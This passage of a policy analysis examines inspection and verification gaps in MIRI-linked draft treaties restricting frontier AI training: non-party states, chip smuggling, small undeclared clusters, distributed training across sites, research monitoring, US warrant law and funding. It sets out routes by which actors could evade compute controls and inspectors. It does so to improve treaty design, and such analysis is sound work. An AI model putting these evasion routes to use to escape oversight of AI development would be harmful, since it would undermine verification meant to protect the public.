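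A non-party could also let inspectors in by separate agreement. Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues would like to repeat this arrangement for AI. Neither draft has a standard form for one, so the parties would have to negotiate each separately.

In a post, MIRI argues that a coalition does not need universal membership if it controls the supply of AI chips. Almost all AI processors come from a couple of TSMC plants, only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three Korean and American companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, an outsider could hardly build modern AI chips. Its existing chips would wear out, and monitors would stop it from training on rented ones. Members would offer countries that joined supervised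 computing and help with costs, and could ban imports of AI services from those that didn't.

The post lists challenge inspections among the measures that would make staying outside the agreement a bad choice. The inspections can stop a member from secretly hosting a non-member's project, but they can't give inspectors access to buildings in the non-member's own territory.

MIRI concedes that researchers might move to non-party countries and that members might hide projects there. It also concedes that firms in those countries could undercut firms in member countries, which would then lobby against joining, and that monitoring non-parties costs money, a burden that would be greatest for small countries. MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, so its argument is strongest when the countries left outside are already weak in AI.

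The claim that old chips will wear out is open to some doubt. In its post on covert projects, MIRI says it knows of no good estimate of how fast chips fail. If a tenth failed each year, the country above would have about 5,900 of its 10,000 left after five years. But Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the remaining chips could do the work of about 1.4 million today. Even at a third of that pace, they could do nearly four times the work the original stock can do today. The stock would become less dangerous only if progress fell below about 11% a year.

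The historical trend reflects the work of a worldwide industry, which one isolated state could not match. MIRI thinks such a state would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage in chips. Export limits would therefore delay such a state, and the length of the delay depends on whether the research ban holds.

Smuggling is the other way chips could end up beyond the clauses' reach. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. China would be inside their proposed coalition, but the same networks could supply buyers outside it. One commenter on MIRI's post asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel, with plenty of money and experience of unusual technology, from buying idle chips and hiring disillusioned researchers. A member of MIRI's team called this a non-trivial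 problem, but replied that few chips would be idle, because running existing models would stay legal, and that governments would crack down on smuggling and recruitment as they do with terrorist groups.

Even in a member state, inspectors might be unable to reach a cartel's data centre if the government didn't control the area. The government would owe access within 24 hours and might be willing to grant it, but couldn't provide it. Neither draft distinguishes this inability from a refusal.

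### Computing that crosses borders

A Canadian company might rent 2,000 AI chips in Norway and employ engineers in India to operate them. If all three countries have joined the agreement, each must admit inspectors to sites on its own territory. Norway would open the data centre, Canada the head office with the contracts and accounts, and India the engineers' office.

The two offices might not qualify as suspected sites, because a host could argue that an office with laptops and no AI chips isn't one. Each country would also have to approve the inspectors coming to it, and each visit would count towards that country's annual 20. The Council would need to call all three inspections at the same time, since the first visit would warn the other two offices. Nothing in Article X prevents this or provides for a joint inspection.

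If the Norwegian data centre is declared, the problem is smaller, because the monitors there can see what the tenant is running. It is still unclear which country must report the training. Each party must report training runs above 10^22 FLOP by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which could mean Canada, where the company is based, or Norway, where the data centre operates. The safe reading is that both must report, because without a rule each might leave it to the other.

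The drafts deal more directly with research split between countries. Article VIII of the ISIA draft forbids parties to assist banned research, and assistance includes funding, hosting, supervision, teaching and supplying chips. The coalition draft has the same rule, which Scher and colleagues explain with a very similar case in which a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Under this rule, a government could not excuse its assistance by saying that most of the project was in another country.

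This settles which states are responsible, but it gives inspectors no new right of entry. The ban on funding and other assistance applies only to parties, meaning governments. Each government only has to prevent companies and individuals from conducting "Banned Research" itself. The rule might therefore not cover a Canadian investor who paid for a laboratory in a non-party country, since paying for research is arguably not conducting it in the ordinary sense. MIRI describes the rule as covering "Parties and their persons", so it probably intended to stop the investor as well, and the text should say so.

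The AI drafts assign the duty to grant access solely by a site's location, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any place under a state's "jurisdiction or control". Under the drafts, Germany would have to grant access to a data centre on an American military base in Germany, though it might have no practical means of doing so. Apparently no state would have to grant access to a ship full of chips on the high seas. Adopting the convention's phrase would largely fix both problems.

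### Sixteen chips in a back room

Someone exploiting this gap with a lawful, undeclared set of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP with the chips running at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

They accept the gap for several reasons. Few individuals own that many chips, so the chip threshold leaves hobbyists alone. Small clusters are also much harder to find, and a lower threshold would oblige governments to look for even smaller ones. A training run of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which supervision begins, would take about a week on 16 chips by their figures, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. They acknowledge that the threshold might have to drop to eight chips.

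Challenge inspections are of little use here. Keeping the chips is lawful, so their presence alone can't justify a visit. Using them for a prohibited run would still be a violation, but outsiders would have trouble learning of it.

The five-year figure is based on the assumption that a dangerous model always needs the same amount of computation. The table shows the results if the threefold yearly improvement continues instead.

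| Years from now | Computation that matches a 10^24 FLOP run today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1 week |

By the fifth year, the run would fall below 10^22 FLOP, and the developer could carry it out without permission and without breaking the hardware or training limit. This would not yet be catastrophic, because the drafters set 10^24 below the level they consider dangerous with 2025 methods. A run a hundred times larger would take a little over four more years to fall below 10^22 FLOP.

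Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would. They worry more about jumps than about the steady trend, because jumps might come with little warning.

The Director-General's 30-day emergency powers cover the cluster size as well as the training limits. But if the size of a safe cluster also shrank by two-thirds each year, it would fall from 16 chips to less than one within three years, and inspectors would have to look for gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer hardware and consider it morally undesirable to try. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

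A more immediate gap concerns clusters just above the threshold. Clusters must be declared within 120 days, but according to the coalition draft's appendix on finding chips, authorities may need up to two years to locate those of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 100 could complete two prohibited runs in that time.

### One run spread over many buildings

A developer who wanted to finish sooner could link small clusters together. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would have 1,600 in total, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if the distance between sites did not slow training. Training over ordinary internet connections would be slower, but even at a fifth of the speed, the run would finish in about three months.

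The drafts prohibit this arrangement because they count chips that work together as one cluster, however far apart they are, but a violation would be hard to prove. Each building would hold 16 H100s, which together draw about 11 kilowatts and are permitted on their own. An inspector who entered one building would need network records to connect its chips to the other 99 sites, and the operators could cut the links as soon as they heard about the first visit.

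The annual limit makes this worse. If all the sites were in one country, inspectors limited to 20 a year would need five years to see them all. An agreement could count linked premises as one site for both requests and the limit. It would then have to specify how much evidence of a link was enough, or the Council could group unrelated buildings to avoid the limit.

The drafters respond mainly by trying to stop people from improving the methods. The coalition draft restricts research on distributed training that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities. The ISIA draft restricts all research on distributed training, as well as research on training methods designed for consumer hardware. Methods already published would remain available under either rule. For clusters of around 16 chips, Scher and colleagues have more confidence in supply-chain tracking, black-market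 monitoring and whistleblowers than in inspections.

### Research without a suspicious building

Banned research may leave files that inspectors could find, but they first need a reason to choose a particular office. A small project does not produce enough heat or unusual traffic to give them one.

MIRI concludes that the chip controls alone, even if they worked perfectly, would block only around a third of AI innovation. It cites early research on recent innovations, which found that about two-thirds needed less computing capacity than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP for their experiments.

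The drafts therefore provide for monitoring people and organisations. Their international bodies would arrange interviews and embedded auditors, and would track the employment of researchers who had worked on or near restricted topics. Article IX of the ISIA draft also covers these researchers' "whereabouts", but the coalition draft does not. For the auditors' role, MIRI gives the hypothetical example of OpenAI becoming a company that only builds products on existing models. American and Chinese auditors would stay there to check that it had stopped developing new models, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

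The coalition draft's whitelist for supervised training is another obstacle to secret research, because a new method usually has to be tested at a larger scale. A secret team could invent a method on a small cluster, but to test it properly, the team would have to reveal it or find hidden chips.

A member of MIRI's team guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped frontier work, algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its present rate. MIRI describes this estimate as a gut feeling, but if correct, it would make a large difference to the small-cluster problem. At that rate, the compute needed for the run in the table would take between 12 and 13 years to fall below 10^22 FLOP, instead of a little over four.

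MIRI admits that it has no precise working definition of restricted research, so an interviewer might not know what to ask about. MIRI also accepts that a different approach to machine intelligence might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and those people might never have appeared on a list. Finally, the plan assumes that humans do the research. If AI systems could do most of it, a secret project could manage without the 500, and MIRI expects that verification would become much harder.

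Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the tracking of people for repression, and suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. Neither draft specifies whether a researcher may decline an interview or bring a lawyer.

### Private property and the search warrant

Most data centres belong to companies. Both drafts would let private owners keep their chips, but they oblige only the state to open a suspected site. A government that promises access therefore needs power under its own law to admit foreign inspectors when an owner refuses.

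The United States solved this problem for chemical weapons with a statute. The relevant part of the U.S. Code works as follows:

1. The government gives the owner and whoever runs the premises written notice. For a challenge inspection, this includes "all appropriate evidence or reasons" from the state that requested it.
2. It asks for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason".
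3. If the owner refuses, the government asks a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner present.
4. For a routine inspection, an administrative warrant is enough. The government must show mainly that the site is subject to inspection and that the selection followed the rules.
5. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant. This requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, supported by a sworn statement, and a specific description of the place and the things to be searched.

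The law therefore requires the most evidence for the inspections where outsiders know the least. It also creates a risk for intelligence services, because the suspected owner may receive some of their evidence before inspectors enter.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, the Justice Department said that chemical manufacturers could expect less privacy because they already worked under heavy regulation and would have declared their plants. It said an undeclared site would probably fall outside that industry, and searching it might require a criminal warrant. Congress later applied this stricter standard to every challenge inspection that an owner refuses. Some critics were not reassured by the department's reasoning, and the Federalist Society's *The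 Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* called the amendment an "obvious difficulty" for the convention's inspections.

The department also considered cases in which the government lacked probable cause. There would be no search, but the United States would still be complying with the convention, because the Verification Annex lets a state take account of its constitutional obligations when it grants access.

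The AI drafts contain no such allowance. If the Council called for an inspection of a privately owned warehouse in Ohio and a judge found the evidence too weak, the United States would be obliged to provide access that it couldn't lawfully give. This could easily happen, since "credible information" may fall well short of probable cause. An anonymous tip or a hacked document, for example, might persuade the Council but not a judge.

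The AI drafts' 24-hour deadline is a further problem, because the government would have to notify the owner, hear the refusal, prepare a sworn statement and find a judge in that time. The Justice Department's testimony allows for searches without a warrant in "exigent circumstances". The government might argue that this covers evidence an owner can delete in minutes, but it would be unwise for a treaty to depend on winning that argument.

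A country could prepare by passing a law before the agreement took effect. It would need at least four things:

- an offence of keeping an undeclared covered cluster, so that a judge has a crime to find probable cause for
- judges available at any hour who may read secret intelligence
- authority for named foreign inspectors to enter with national officials, open servers and read logs
- a penalty for owners who obstruct, which the American chemical weapons statute already provides.

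The chemical weapons statute would be a poor template for the third item. It generally keeps inspectors away from research and personnel data unless the convention requires access, and those records might matter most in an AI inspection.

A lower standard of proof is possible for some sites. *Consents, warrants, and complementary access* describes the American statute on the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which also begins with the owner's consent but provides for an administrative warrant if the owner refuses. Congress might do the same for AI data centres if it first made them a closely regulated industry. Governments could also make advance consent to inspection a condition of buying AI chips. Both ideas suit companies that follow the rules, but it is unclear whether either would cover a buyer of smuggled chips who had registered nothing.

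Copying the convention's constitutional allowance into an AI agreement would protect the United States from a breach it couldn't avoid. It would also weaken the inspection right unevenly, because a country whose officials can enter a building without a judge's approval would have to admit inspectors, while one with strong privacy rights could lawfully keep them out. The American statute has an even larger exception, which lets the President deny an inspection that may threaten national security. If other states wrote the same exception into their own laws, they could refuse inspections at the sites that caused the most concern.

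Neither MIRI-linked draft covers warrants or an owner's refusal to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite the American chemical weapons law as a precedent for regulating private industry, and the constitutional power to take private property for public use as a way to gather chips. The ISIA draft requires new domestic laws only for penalties on restricted research. Each country would presumably set its own rules on warrants and refusals, but the 24-hour deadline would apply even if it had not done so.

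### Who pays

Neither draft sets aside money for challenge inspections. Under the ISIA draft, the Conference of the Parties would adopt the regular budget, and Article III bases the parties' contributions on the United Nations scale, with a minimum and maximum that the Council sets. A small country would therefore pay something towards inspecting a large one.

The coalition draft relies on its two founders for the regular budget, which should please poorer members, and MIRI expects the founders to bear much of the early cost of monitoring. But the parties conduct inspections with their own resources, and the draft doesn't specify whether a third country that sent inspectors could reclaim the expense. The Executive Council also adopts the budget by consensus, so either founder could block funding for the inspection system without voting against an inspection.

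Private owners have the weakest position. If the US government takes their chips for public use, the Constitution entitles them to compensation. But if inspectors shut a data centre for two days and find nothing, any claim would depend on the law of the country where the data centre is located.
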